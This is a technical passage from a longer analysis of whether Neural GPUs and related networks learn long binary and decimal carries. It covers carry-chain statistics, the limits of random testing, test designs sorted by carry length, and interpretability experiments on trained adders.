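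Take two random d-bit numbers in which every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A carry that passes through at least k positions needs one generating position with k propagating positions directly above it. A position generates with probability 1/4 and propagates with probability 1/2, so the probability that a chain of this length starts at a given position is 1/4 × 2^−k, or 2^−(k+2). The top k positions don't have enough room above them, which leaves d − k possible starting points. The average number of such chains in one addition is therefore

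(d − k) × 2^−(k+2)

For d = 2,000 and k = 20, that is 1,980 divided by 4,194,304, or about one chain in 2,100 additions. For k = 30, it is one in 2.2 million. (The formula counts chains, not sums that contain one, but the two are nearly equal for chains this rare.)

The table gives the average number of chains in 10,000 random sums.

| Positions passed | 20-bit numbers | 100-bit numbers | 2,000-bit numbers |
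|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 1,172 | 7,422 | 155,859 |
| At least 10 | 24 | 220 | 4,858 |
| At least 15 | 0.4 | 6.5 | 151 |
| At least 20 | impossible | 0.2 | 4.7 |
| At least 30 | impossible | 0.0002 | 0.005 |

The figure of 2^−k that Price and colleagues give, about one in a million for 20 places, is the probability that a carry already under way continues for k places. A 2,000-bit sum has 1,980 places where a 20-place chain could start, and on average a quarter of them generate a carry, so the probability that the sum contains such a chain is about 500 times as high.

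In decimal, the corresponding figure is 10^−k. (The paper prints 10^k, which must be a slip.) Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 add up to 10 or more, so the average number of chains is 0.45 × (d − k) × 10^−k. About one in 240,000 random 100-digit decimal additions contains a carry that travels at least 7 places. Most of the decimal adders in the seed study failed at 7 to 9 places, so random tests would almost never have exposed these failures.

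### The longest carry in a typical sum

Computer designers studied this question long before anyone trained a network to add, because the longest carry determines the speed of some adding circuits. In 1946, Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann showed that the longest carry in a sum of two random n-bit numbers is at most log₂ n positions long on average. Schay later put the average at about log₂ n − 0.65, according to *Addition in log2 n + O(1) Steps on Average* by Beigel, Gasarch and colleagues. Both results count the position that generates the carry, so the carry passes through one fewer position than they give. For 2,000-bit numbers, log₂ n is just under 11, and the longest carry passes through about 9 positions on average.

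Beigel and colleagues give a short proof that the average can't be much larger than log₂ n. Wherever a carry passes through a position, the two numbers have opposite bits there, so someone who knows the second number and where the chain begins can work out the first number's bits along the chain. Stating where the chain begins takes about log₂ n bits. If the chain is much longer than that, the first number can be described in fewer bits than it contains. But at most about one number in 2^i can be shortened by i bits, so each additional position beyond log₂ n roughly halves the probability of the chain.

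The length of the longest carry varies little from one random sum to another. Pippenger (2002), in *Analysis of Carry Propagation in Addition*, gives an elementary derivation of Donald Knuth's formula for the average length, which is log₂ n plus a small term that rises and falls within fixed bounds as n grows. He also shows that the variance stays bounded, so even for extremely long numbers, the longest carry in most sums is within a few places of the average.

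Going from 20 bits to 2,000 makes the numbers a hundred times as long, but it adds only about log₂ 100, or between 6 and 7, places to the typical longest carry. The longest carry passes through two or three positions on average in 20-bit sums and about nine in 2,000-bit sums. A 20-bit sum can contain a carry that long, and a large training set will include some. The 2015 tests therefore relied heavily on the networks' ability to move digits over long distances, but they usually required no carry longer than those in training.

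### What a perfect score rules out

Suppose an adder fails on every sum in which a carry has to pass through at least some fixed number of positions, and gets all other sums right. The next table shows how often it would get a perfect score on random 2,000-bit sums.

| Shortest chain it loses | Share of sums with such a chain | Perfect on 100 sums | Perfect on 1,000 sums | Perfect on 10,000 sums |
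|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 4 in 10 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 15 | 1 in 66 | 22% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 20 | 1 in 2,100 | 95% | 62% | 1% |
| 25 | 1 in 68,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 86% |
| 30 | 1 in 2.2 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.5% |

An adder that fails on every carry of 30 places would almost certainly add 10,000 random pairs of numbers correctly. A researcher would need to test about 6.5 million random pairs to have a 95% chance of catching the failure.

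The table also shows which faults a perfect score can rule out. At the 95% confidence level, 100 correct sums rule out an adder that always fails once a carry reaches a certain length, if that length is 14 places or less. A thousand correct sums raise this limit to 17 places, and 10,000 raise it to 20. Doubling the number of sums or their length raises it by only about one place. These limits apply to a single network tested once. The evidence is weaker for a network picked from 729 networks because it did well on the same problems.

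We can't tell which column applies to the 2015 results, because neither Kaiser and Sutskever's paper nor the instructions Kaiser and Price supply with the released code give the number of test cases. A network that lost every carry of 20 places would have had a reasonable chance of a perfect score on anything up to a few thousand cases. Kaiser and Sutskever's best adders may have carried much further than that, or without limit, but the scores can't show it. So the two papers' findings on addition don't conflict.

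Even poorer adders could meet the standard that Price and colleagues used, which was under 1% error on longer problems. An adder that lost every carry of 12 places or more would meet it on random 100-bit sums. An adder that lost every carry of 4 places or more would meet it on random 100-digit decimal sums. Researchers who choose settings by this measure therefore have no basis for preferring a network that carries 100 places over one that carries 12.

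### The carries in the training set

By the same formula, about 24 of Kaiser and Sutskever's 10,000 training sums of 20 bits would contain a chain of 10 or more positions, and on average fewer than one would contain a chain of 15. The longest possible chain at this length, 19 positions, occurs about once in two million sums, so 10,000 examples would have only a half-percent chance of including one.

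Shorter numbers add a few more long carry chains. Over all lengths from 1 to 20 bits, the set of 200,000 sums would contain about 134 chains of at least 10 positions and one of at least 15. Describing the networks as trained on 20-bit numbers therefore exaggerates how much they were trained on long carries. Their training data included thousands of carries across three or four positions, but almost none across fifteen or more.

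Long carries are even rarer in decimal. A training set of the same size, with numbers of up to 20 digits, would contain about five carry chains of at least 5 positions and have a less than even chance of containing one of 6. Price and colleagues don't state how many examples they used, so these figures may not match their training sets exactly. With ten times as many examples, the longest chain likely to appear would be only one position longer in decimal, or a little over three in binary.

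### Random products and Wei's step counts

Products are harder to analyse, because a column can receive many partial products and the carries depend on the order in which a procedure adds them. Izsak and Pippenger (2008), in *Carry Propagation in Multiplication by Constants*, study the multiplication of a random n-bit number by a fixed odd constant of at least 3, which amounts to adding several shifted copies of the number. They use carry-save adders, circuits that turn three numbers into two with the same total without passing any carry along a chain. These reduce the copies to two, which an ordinary adder then adds.

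Izsak and Pippenger show that the longest carry in this final addition follows nearly the same distribution as in a sum of two independent random n-bit numbers, and the difference disappears as n grows. This holds for any order of the earlier additions. Their theorem covers a fixed multiplier rather than two random factors, but it gives good reason to expect that long carries are also rare in random products.

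We can partly check the carries in Wei's random test pairs using his multiplier's step counts. In his grid, the last partial product reaches column 0 after n − 1 steps, or 4,095 steps for 4,096-bit numbers. The automaton stopped after 4,106 steps, so the carries needed at most about 11 more steps.

The number of steps beyond n rises slowly, from 2 at 16 bits to 6 at 256, 8 at 1,024 and 10 at 4,096, though Wei summarizes the counts as roughly n + 2. The excess grows by about one step each time n doubles, as does the longest carry in a random sum. This suggests that the test pairs never required a long carry at the end of the calculation, but Wei doesn't report the carry lengths or say whether each count is an average over the pairs or the largest value.

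A small excess also can't rule out long carries earlier in the run. Consider 3 × 43, which is the sum of 43 and 86:

0101011 + 1010110 = 10000001

When 3 is multiplied by 43, position 1 generates a carry and the next five positions propagate it. If the bits of 3 run down the rows of Wei's grid and the bits of 43 run across the columns, the carry moves up one row per step, just as the next partial products arrive. The correct rule takes n + 2 steps for n-bit numbers, including one to confirm that nothing changes. The same pattern extends to any even number of bits. In the 4,096-bit version, the carry passes through 4,095 positions, yet the rule takes 4,098 steps, fewer than the count Wei gives for random pairs.

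The rarity of long chains is therefore better evidence than the step counts. If random products behave like random sums, there is only about a 5% chance that any of the 50 pairs at 4,096 bits contained a chain of 20 or more. The likely lack of long chains is less of a problem for Wei's multiplier than for a Neural GPU, because rounding stops small errors from building up along a chain.

### A test sorted by carry length

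A better test would set the carry length in advance instead of leaving it to chance. To build an addition problem with a chain of length k, the tester would put two 1s at a random position, then fill each of the next k positions with a 1 and a 0, choosing at random which number gets the 1. The position after that would get equal bits to stop the chain, and all remaining positions would get random digits. If a longer chain appeared elsewhere, the tester would discard the problem and draw another.

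Each long-carry problem needs a partner without the carry, because a network that can't detect the start of a long chain might guess. A network that always assumed a carry would get every long-carry problem right and every partner wrong. To make the partner, replace the two 1s at the start of the chain with two 0s, which leaves that position's digit in the answer unchanged but flips the next k + 1 digits. Price and colleagues' sums to b^k and b^k − 1 provide a similar contrast. For multiplication, 3 × 43 = 10000001 and 3 × 42 = 01111110 form such a pair, since changing one input bit changes all eight digits of the answer.

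The random positions and digits separate the effect of a long carry from the effect of an unusual pattern. The sum 11…1 + 1 has the longest possible chain, but it is also very regular, as is the alternating pattern in 43. A network that fails on 11…1 + 1 might be losing the carry or mishandling a long row of identical digits. If it also fails on chains of the same length made of irregular digits, the carry is the more likely cause. The sum 11…1 + 1 is still worth including as a worst case. Short numbers with many leading zeros belong in a separate group, since they need no long carry and test whether a network leaves empty places alone.

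The results should go on a graph of error rate against k, because a single average would hide how errors depend on chain length. Suppose that one network has a 1% chance of losing a carry at each position it passes. It will fail on about 10% of chains of length 10, 26% of chains of length 30 and 63% of chains of length 100. Another network, which can carry across at most 20 places, will make no errors up to that length and fail on every longer chain. Both might do well on random 100-bit sums, but the graph would distinguish them. Recording which digits are wrong also helps to identify the fault. Errors only in the k + 1 digits that depend on the carry suggest that the network mishandled the carry, whereas errors elsewhere suggest another fault.

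Such a test needs few problems. If a network gets all N problems of a given length right, its error rate at that length is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. So 300 correct answers bound the error rate at 1%, and 3,000 bound it at 0.1%. Testing 20 different lengths with 95% confidence in all 20 bounds together takes about 600 problems per length for the 1% bound, or 12,000 in total. Separate bounds for the partners take the same numbers again.

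Random sampling would take far longer. To collect 300 sums with a carry of at least 20 places, a researcher would have to draw about 640,000 random pairs of 2,000-bit numbers. Carries of at least 30 places would require about 650 million pairs.

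## Why the carry stops: reach, training data, drifting values or symmetric inputs

Sorting test sums by carry length shows the length at which an adder starts to fail, but not why it fails. The cells may have too few steps to pass information far enough. Training on short numbers may never have required a long carry. The value that represents the carry may drift as it moves, or cells that all follow the same rule may fail on very regular inputs. The published results rule out reach and symmetry as causes of the lost carries, but the effects of training data and drift are harder to separate.

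### Enough steps to cross the whole number

Each CGRU in a Neural GPU can carry an influence two cells in each direction, because a neighbour's reset gate depends on the cell beyond that neighbour. The standard model applies two CGRUs per step, so its reach is 4 cells per step, or 4n cells after n steps. For two 20-bit numbers, its reach is 164 cells on a strip only 41 cells long.

An adder only needs to move information one cell per step, a quarter of the maximum speed. The lowest digits of two d-bit numbers start d + 1 cells apart. If the second number's lowest digit travels to the start of the row and the carry then travels back over d places, the path is 2d + 1 cells long, and the network takes exactly 2d + 1 steps.

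A slow carry rule would not produce a fixed limit of 20 places, because a Neural GPU takes more steps on longer numbers. A learned rule could move the carry more slowly than the architecture allows. In the automata of Zhechev and Walas, for example, a carry needed about 3.5 steps per place. But when a carry crosses the whole number, the length of its path and the number of steps the network takes both grow in proportion to d. A network with enough steps to carry across 20 digits therefore has enough to carry across 30. The networks of Price and colleagues usually failed at 30 digits, even after training with 20-digit carries.

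The seed study shows that limited reach does not explain why the carry stopped in most of its models. One decimal adder carried across 112 places, while 94% of the models with the same design, and so the same reach, stopped at 7 to 9.

### What short training sums leave open

A carry in a sum of two 20-bit numbers can pass through at most 19 places. A rule that drops every carry after 20 places is therefore right on every possible training sum, and its loss can be as low as that of the correct rule. Even a rule that drops every carry of 12 places or more gets only about one in 2,000 random 20-bit sums wrong, according to the formula for random sums.

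If the limit comes from the training data, carries should start to fail at the length where they become too rare to affect training. The results fit this well, since carries at the binary limit of about 20 places and at the decimal limit of about 6 are about equally rare. No other explanation considered here predicts that match.

He and Wu (2027), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, prove a theorem about when short examples can determine a rule for all lengths. They call a quantity a coordinate if it keeps taking new values as inputs get longer, as a position or a count does. Suppose a learner's answers depend on a coordinate. Then for any training size there is a twin that behaves identically on all the training inputs and differently on some longer input. If the answers depend only on a finite set of symbols, states and comparisons, there is some finite size at which correct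 behaviour guarantees correct behaviour on everything the learner's memory can hold. For one procedure for binary addition, He and Wu find that inputs up to size 9 already contain every situation that will ever arise. (To benefit from this, a learner has to match the procedure's internal moves as well as its answers.)

The hand-written adding automaton doesn't use a cell's position. Its cells hold 0, 1 or 2, and a cell that receives a carry after 100 places is in the same situation as one that receives it after two. To stop a carry after 20 places, the automaton would need extra states that record how far the carry has come. A Neural GPU cell holds 24 or more real numbers, enough to store such a record without an explicit counter. For example, if a carry's value falls a little at every place, the value records the distance, and longer carries than those in training produce new values.

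However, networks trained on short distances are not always limited to short distances. In every 20-bit training sum, the digits of the second number have to influence cells 21 places away. The same networks then handle random 100-digit sums, where the distance is 101 cells, and the best models of Kaiser and Sutskever managed 2,001. So these networks can move digits much farther than they did in training, but they failed to extend carries in the same way, even when the training sums included long carries. Carries may be harder to learn precisely because a carry has to interact with the local digits at every place, while moving a digit requires only copying.

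### Running parity, where no place absorbs the signal

Researchers have studied this kind of extension more closely with running parity, often called prefix sums. The input is a string of bits, and each output bit is 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd. A 0 passes on the incoming parity and a 1 flips it, so every position propagates a signal, in the sense used for carries. Even a random 32-bit string requires a signal to cross 31 places, so long chains are not rare in the training data.

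Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained convolutional networks on 10,000 strings of 32 bits. The networks repeat one block of four layers, much as a Neural GPU repeats its CGRUs. Networks trained with 9, 10 and 11 repetitions got 25%, 31% and 35% of 40-bit strings right when tested with the same number of repetitions, and more than 90% right when tested with more.

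These experiments also show that sufficient reach does not guarantee correct answers. The network with 9 repetitions has 40 layers, each of which extends its reach by one cell. It can therefore connect the first and last bits of a 40-bit string, but it got three quarters of those strings wrong. Schwarzschild and colleagues also trained networks of 132, 264 and 528 layers with separate weights in every layer. The highest accuracies were 53% on 40-bit strings and 27% on 44-bit strings, both from networks shallower than 528 layers.

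Extra repetitions help only up to a point. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, found that wider networks of the same type got 0% of 512-bit strings right. On 48-bit strings, accuracy rose and then collapsed as the repetitions continued, a failure they call overthinking. They made two changes:

- **Recall** gives the original input to the block again at every repetition.
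- **Progressive loss** runs the network for a random number of repetitions and then trains it to reach the answer from whatever state it is in. This discourages rules that work only at a particular repetition.

With both recall and progressive loss, networks trained on 32-bit strings solved 97.12% of 512-bit strings after about 200 repetitions. Networks with recall alone reached the same accuracy but needed about twice as many repetitions, while networks with progressive loss alone solved only a few of the 512-bit strings.

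The training strings were no longer than before, so their length alone cannot determine where a network fails. This weakens the case that training data alone explains the lost carries, although every parity example has a long chain and not every addition example does.

Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, trace success on longer strings to a property they call path independence. A network has it if, for a given input, it settles into the same behaviour from any starting state. After training on 32-bit strings, a path-independent network scored 100% on 64-bit strings, and one without the property scored 66.66%. (Anil and colleagues measure some of their parity results bit by bit. If they did so here, guessing would already score 50%.)

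They then tested whether path independence caused better accuracy on longer strings. They retrained 12 networks, starting half of the examples from random noise or varying the number of repetitions. Both changes made the networks more path independent and more accurate on longer strings. A penalty on path independence had the opposite effect.

A Neural GPU's final state must depend on its starting state, because the network receives the problem only once, as that starting state. When a carry disappears halfway across a sum, the network can recover it only if the grid still holds the digits that produced it.

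More recent parity results also show large differences between designs. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a recurrent network that reads one bit at a time. After training only on short sequences, it sometimes stays correct on sequences thousands of times longer. In *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (2026), ordinary recurrent networks and LSTMs score 100% on a parity test, while three kinds of transformer score about 50%, the same as guessing. The recurrent networks keep and update the parity in one place, so they don't have to pass a signal from cell to cell.

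In the closest comparable result for addition, Zhechev and Walas trained adders on numbers of up to 3 bits and found at least 98% of the output bits correct on every width up to 8. This is limited evidence that the adders handle long carries. Carries longer than two places cannot occur in 3-bit sums and are uncommon in 8-bit ones, so an adder that dropped every carry after two places would still get a little over 97% of the bits right.

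### A carry that fades

A simple model shows how drift could produce a limit near 20 places. Suppose that a generating column creates a carry signal of strength 1, each place passes on 97% of the strength it receives, and a cell treats the signal as a carry only if it is above 0.5. After k places the strength is 0.97^k:

| Places passed | Strength of the carry signal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.970 |
| 10 | 0.737 |
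| 20 | 0.544 |
| 22 | 0.512 |
| 23 | 0.496 |

The carry survives 20 places and fails at 23. A network with this fault would still add nearly all random numbers correctly.

Now suppose each cell also sets the signal to 1 if it is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. The next cell then always receives 0.97, so the millionth place is no harder than the first. Wei's rounding step works this way.

Without restoration, any constant loss sets a limit. If each place keeps a share ρ of the signal, the strength falls to 0.5 after

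L = ln(0.5) / ln(ρ)

places. Solving for ρ gives the loss that would account for each threshold in the seed study of decimal adders:

| Carry threshold | Share of the signal kept at each place |
|---|---|
| 7 places | 90.6% |
| 9 places | 92.6% |
| 33 places | 97.9% |
| 52 places | 98.7% |
| 112 places | 99.4% |

To carry across 1,000 places, a network would have to keep 99.93% of the carry's strength at each place. Training on short carries does little to make it that precise, since a carry that keeps 92% at each place is still easy to read after five places.

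Other experiments suggest that drift is a problem in networks of this kind. Bansal and colleagues measured how much the state of their maze-solving networks changed from one repetition to the next. The changes shrank as the network settled when it had recall, but grew out of control when it didn't. A Neural GPU's values could fade or get stuck but not grow without limit, because its tanh keeps them between −1 and 1. The hard nonlinearities of Freivalds and Liepins and the tanh cutoff should both reduce drift, and both improved generalization, but only in tests on random numbers.

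Dropout provides some evidence against drift. Kaiser and Sutskever applied it at every step of training, and it is a much larger disturbance than a 3% loss. They found it interesting that the Neural GPU could learn symbolic algorithms without any discrete state, and that dropout and noise only improved its results. A network that works under such conditions must tolerate damaged values, but it doesn't necessarily repair them. In the fading model, a threshold of 0.5 tolerates a large loss of strength, but the next place still receives the weakened signal.

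### Periodic inputs

Price and colleagues also found failures on very symmetric inputs, where cells that share one rule have a theoretical weakness. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) prove this weakness in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* for Neural GPUs whose strip closes into a ring, so that the last cell is a neighbour of the first. The proof assumes that the biases, like the kernels, are the same all along the strip.

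Suppose the input on the ring repeats every p cells. Each cell then has the same surroundings as the cell p places further on. Since both follow the same rule, they still match after one step, and so after any number of steps. If a longer ring repeats the same pattern more times, its cells have the same surroundings as those on the shorter ring, so they go through the same states. No such network can distinguish six 1s from seven 1s, or tell in general whether a periodic input has even or odd length. It therefore cannot perform every computation that a computer can.

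This theorem does not apply to the trained models. Kaiser and Sutskever's convolution treats every position outside the grid as 0, so cells at the ends have different surroundings from those in the middle. Pérez and colleagues prove that Neural GPUs with this zero padding can perform any computation if their values have unlimited precision. The operator sign also occurs only once in each input, so even 1111+1111 is not periodic in the required sense.

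A weaker form of the argument does apply. In the middle of a long run of equal digits, neighbouring cells behave identically until influence from an edge or the sign reaches them. In a sum of two 100-digit numbers, however, no cell is more than 50 cells from an edge or the sign, so influence travelling at full speed reaches every cell within the first 13 of the 201 steps.

Pérez and colleagues say that a trained Neural GPU got products such as 11111111 × 11111111 wrong whenever the factors had eight or more 1s. They leave the connection with their theorem to future work. This example doesn't show whether symmetry or carrying caused the error, because the product also involves heavy carries, with eight partial products in its middle column.

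The long-carry sums are better evidence because their digits have no regular pattern. Price and colleagues drew random pairs of numbers with a chosen total, and the adders still failed. The sums do have some hidden regularity, since every column that propagates a carry adds up to 1 in binary or 9 in decimal. A network that reduces each column to its total ends up with a long row of identical cells, and only the carry can make them differ. The carry signal then has to cross the row, which is the same difficulty as before.

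### What fits the spread of seeds

An explanation of the lost carries has to account for two findings. The decimal adders fell into two groups, with almost no thresholds between 9 and 33 places. Most models also failed on the same long carries, so averaging them could not fix these errors, although it could fix the errors with leading zeros.

About 60 of the models carried across 33 places or more, so neither limited reach nor symmetric inputs can explain why the others failed. Both would affect every model, because all of them have the same architecture.

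Training data can also explain the shared failure, since no model had to learn long carries. It allows for differences between seeds too, because many rules agree on short carries and differ on longer ones. However, training data alone does not explain a gap. Drift does not explain one either if the loss per place varies smoothly from seed to seed, because models that keep between 92.6% and 97.9% of the signal should then be common and would fill the gap.

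A small change to the fading model can produce two groups. Suppose that each place multiplies the signal by a weight g and applies tanh, so that a value x becomes tanh(gx). With g = 1.05, a signal that starts at 1 falls to 0.78, then 0.68, and drops below 0.5 after seven places. With g = 1.2, it falls at first but settles at about 0.66. The signal stays above 0.5 only if g is greater than about 1.10. Both versions give the right answer on carries of six places or fewer, so training on random decimal sums would rarely distinguish them, and the seed could determine whether a model's g ends up above or below 1.10.

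Training data and drift together fit both findings. Short training carries let the signal fade, it does fade in most seeds, and averaging cannot help when most of the models have lost the carry. They also fit the similar rarity of the binary and decimal limits, because how often long carries appear in training determines how long the signal has to last. But under the tanh model, the better group would never fail, whereas every real model had a threshold. Interference from other values in the grid might occasionally push even a restored signal below the line. This is a guess, and no one has published measurements that would test it.

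The two groups could also arise without any drift if the models learned two different kinds of rule. One kind might use only a fixed number of columns below each digit, while the other passes the carry from place to place. This explanation can't be told apart from fading by looking at the models' answers, since both would produce the same sudden rise in errors.

### Following the signal from place to place

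To tell a learned limit from drift, researchers would have to measure the carry signal inside models on both sides of the gap. Training 100 decimal adders with Price and colleagues' design should produce five or six with thresholds of at least 33 places and dozens with thresholds of 7 to 9 places.

The test problems would be pairs of sums that differ only in whether a carry starts at the bottom of a long chain. For each pair, the researchers would record every cell's values at every step. They could then fit a linear readout, a weighted sum of a cell's values, that detects an incoming carry after one to five places. They would apply the same readout further along the chain and plot its strength against distance. Subtracting one recording from the other wouldn't be enough to isolate the carry, because the changed digits also move through the grid.

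If the signal drifts, its strength should decline from the first few places, long before the model makes an error. In the simple fading model, an adder with a threshold of 8 would keep about 92% of the signal per place, and one with a threshold of 52 would keep about 98.7%. The researchers could therefore predict each model's threshold from carries of five places or fewer, all of which it gets right. If training produced a rule with a built-in limit, signal strength should stay level and then drop suddenly. In the models that carry far, a level curve over dozens of places would indicate that the cells restore the signal.

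A falling curve could also mean that the carry changes form as it travels, so the original readout no longer detects it. Fitting a new readout at each distance would test this. If the new readouts still separate the two sums clearly where the original readout fails, the state still contains the carry information.

To test whether fading causes the failure, the researchers could take a model with a threshold of 8 and restore the carry signal to its initial strength at place 5, without changing the cell's other values. If fading is the cause, the carry should reach about place 13. If the limit depends on a count stored in other values, or on a fixed window of columns, the carry should still fail near place 8. The test works only if the trained cells contain a carry signal that moves from place to place.

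## Whether the cells compute a carry

An adder that passes a carry from column to column gives the same answers as one that works out each digit from the 20 columns below it, unless a carry has to travel more than 20 places. Researchers have to examine the values in a trained network's cells to find out which adder it resembles.

The architecture of a Neural GPU forces every cell to update from a small window around it. A network that reversed its input or got every sum wrong would also update this way, so local updates are not evidence that the cells compute a carry.

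### What would count as a carry

Suppose someone reads a number r(i) from the cells at position i, using the same recipe at every position. The cells compute a carry if r meets three conditions:

- **Reading:** r(i) equals c(i), the true carry into position i, on the sums that the network gets right.
- **Formula:** r(i+1) = x(i)y(i) OR (x(i) XOR y(i))r(i).
- **Effect:** if someone changes r(i) and leaves the rest of the state alone, the digits from position i upwards change as the formulas predict.

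Reading the correct carry out of the cells is weak evidence by itself that they compute one. Rearranging the formula for the sum digit gives c(i) = x(i) XOR y(i) XOR s(i), so any network that holds both input digits and the correct output digit also holds enough information to calculate the carry. A powerful enough decoder can do that calculation itself and find a carry that the network never used. A linear readout with a threshold is a fairer test. From those three digits alone, it could get at most about 75% of random cases right, so only a score well above that counts as evidence.

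If every reading is correct, the formula holds automatically, so only wrong readings test it. Adders that lose long carries provide many of these. In 01011 + 10101 = 100000, a carry from position 0 crosses the other four positions. If r drops to 0 at position 3, the formula requires it to stay 0 at all higher positions, and the answer should be 011000. An adder with a fixed window could give the same wrong answer, so researchers would have to check that the wrong digits begin where the reading fails.

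The condition on effects distinguishes a carry that the network uses from one that only appears in its state. Ladner and Fischer's circuit, which joins runs of positions in pairs, computes the right carry at every position. But changing the carry at one position doesn't change the carry at the next, because the circuit computes them separately. In a network that passes the carry along, all higher positions should be consistent with the changed carry.

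### Pictures of the state

Kaiser and Sutskever published a video of their trained networks' states, with −1 in white, 1 in black and values in between in grey. They do not describe any carrying in it, and a carry fading from 0.9 to 0.8 would be hard to see in shades of grey.

Freivalds and Liepins printed all 96 maps of a multiplier's state, step by step, as it multiplied two random 50-bit numbers. Many show diagonal streaks. Either a carry moving one cell per step or a digit moving to meet another digit would leave such a streak, and the diagonal gates are designed to produce this movement. Their pictures of a network sorting 100 numbers also contain diagonal patterns, and sorting involves no carries. If random products behave like random sums, the longest carry at this size typically passes through only about four positions, which would make a very short streak in a picture 101 cells wide.

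Price and colleagues measured lost carries from the networks' answers, not their internal states. A brief literature search found no published test of whether a Neural GPU's cells hold a carry.

### A channel that long carries need

The closest direct evidence comes from the neural cellular automata that Zhechev and Walas trained to add 4- and 8-bit numbers. Each cell holds 16 numbers, called channels, and updates from a 7 × 7 window. One channel keeps the input visible throughout the run. The loss covers only the discs of cells that display the answer, so training doesn't specify how the network should carry.

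Fifteen trained adders were tested on every possible pair of inputs. Eleven of the thirteen 4-bit adders got all 256 sums right, and the other two got one sum wrong each. The two 8-bit adders made 7 and 6 errors on 65,536 sums. These tests include the rare cases that random tests miss. In 128 of the 8-bit sums, a carry starts at position 0 and passes through all seven positions above it, and each 8-bit adder must have got at least 121 of these sums right.

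Adders trained on numbers of up to 3 bits still got few output bits wrong at 8 bits, while those trained on at most 2 bits got steadily worse as the numbers grew. Zhechev and Walas suggest this is because 3 bits is the smallest width with a position between the lowest and the highest, and so the smallest that requires a position to receive a carry and pass it on. They didn't test this explanation.

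The delay of about 3.5 steps for each extra position in a carry chain shows that something travels along it. In the sum 127 + 1, several hidden channels show a front that moves up from the lowest bit over about 30 steps, while the higher output bits stay close to neutral until it arrives. (The hand-written automaton would show a 1 in those places until the carry came.)

Any local adder that handles long chains correctly must show a delay that grows with distance. With a 7 × 7 window, a signal can move at most three cells per step, and each disc is about nine cells across, so a signal needs at least about three steps to get from one disc to the next. Training also encouraged fast answers, because the loss counted errors at every step of the run. The delay shows that the upper digits depend on information from below, but the same delay could occur if the network moved input digits up the grid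 rather than a carry.

To test cause and effect, Zhechev and Walas set one hidden channel to zero at every step and ran the adders again. Removing most channels damaged every kind of sum. In each of three adders, though, removing one particular channel damaged mainly the sums with long carries:

| Adder | Channel set to zero | Carry-free sums still right | Long-carry sums still right |
|---|---|---|---|
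| First 8-bit adder | 5 | 90% | 18% |
| Second 8-bit adder | 11 | 90% | 0% |
| 4-bit adder | 5 | 88% | 0% |

(A long carry here is one that passes through at least two positions after the one that generated it. Zhechev and Walas count the generating position too and call this a chain of three.)

This is good evidence that the adders handle carries partly separately from the rest of the sum. The low figures are more reliable than the high ones because they come from more test sums. Only 10 of the 8-bit test sums had no carry, so the 90% figure means nine out of ten, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. About 45 of the 128 random test sums should have contained a long carry.

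Zhechev and Walas conclude that removing the channel breaks exactly the additions that need a carry. Their figures don't fully support this, because they leave out sums whose carries pass through one position or none. The experiment also doesn't show that the channel equals the carry. The channel might hold something the carry needs to move, such as a marker for propagating columns.

The wrong answers would help to settle this. If zero in that channel means "no carry", the damaged adder should add each column separately, without carrying. For 127 + 1, it should output 01111110, or 126, instead of 128. Zhechev and Walas report how often the answers were wrong but not what they were. Their code is public, so someone could check this without training anything new.

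Even if the channel does hold a carry, these adders work only for a limited number of steps. The networks were trained on runs of 64 to 128 steps, and three of the four models run for longer had lost most of their right answers by step 256. At 3.5 steps per position, a carry could pass through about 34 positions in 128 steps, so a longer chain would need a run beyond the range where the answers are stable. With 8-bit numbers, a carry can pass through at most seven positions after the one that generates it, which makes a chain of 8 counting that position.

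Another network in the same paper shows why an output labelled "carry" is poor evidence of whether a network carries. Zhechev and Walas trained it to perform eight operations on 8-bit numbers, including addition, and to output the final carry as a separate bit. It got at least 98.6% of the main result bits right for every operation, but its final carry bit was no better than chance for addition and subtraction. They suggest that the carry wave is hard to sustain while the grid handles other operations.

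Long carry chains can't fully explain the failure on the final carry. In half of random additions, the two top bits are equal, so the final carry is 1 if both are 1 and 0 if both are 0, whatever the lower bits are. A rule that used only the top bits and guessed in the other cases would be right 75% of the time. The network seems to have failed to produce the final carry at all, even though it handled most of the carries inside the sum. These results come from a single unfinished run with 64 test cases per operation.

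### Swapping one carry between two runs

Setting a channel to zero can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Replacing the channel's value with one from another real run avoids much of this problem. For example, 0111 + 0001 can be paired with 0110 + 0000. The two sums differ only in the lowest column, which generates a carry in the first and kills it in the second. The carry into position 2 is therefore 1 in the first sum and 0 in the second.

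Now run both sums and exchange only that carry. The formulas predict these answers:

| Sum | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 0111 + 0001 | 1000 (8) | 0100 (4) |
| 0110 + 0000 | 0110 (6) | 1010 (10) |

A carry into position 2 is worth 4, so exchanging it lowers one total by 4 and raises the other by 4. Neither new total is correct for either sum. If a network produced 0100 and 1010, that would be strong evidence that the exchanged values act as a carry, because copying the other run's answer can't produce those results.

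The swap must change only the carry and keep the digit the same. After the first step of 0111 + 0001 in the hand-written automaton, position 1 holds a 2, which stands for a digit of 0 and a carry of 1. In the partner run, the same cell holds a 1, which stands for a digit of 1 and no carry. Replacing the whole cell changes both the digit and the carry, and the answer is 0110. Replacing only the carry turns the 2 into a 0, and the answer is 0100, as predicted.

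Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, ran this kind of test on a small recurrent network that adds 4-bit numbers and gets all 256 sums right. The network reads one column at a time, lowest first, and keeps 16 numbers in a GRU, the gated unit that the Neural GPU's update comes from. Chang and colleagues searched the network's memory for the carries into positions 1, 2 and 3, then measured how often a swap gave the output that the carry formula predicts.

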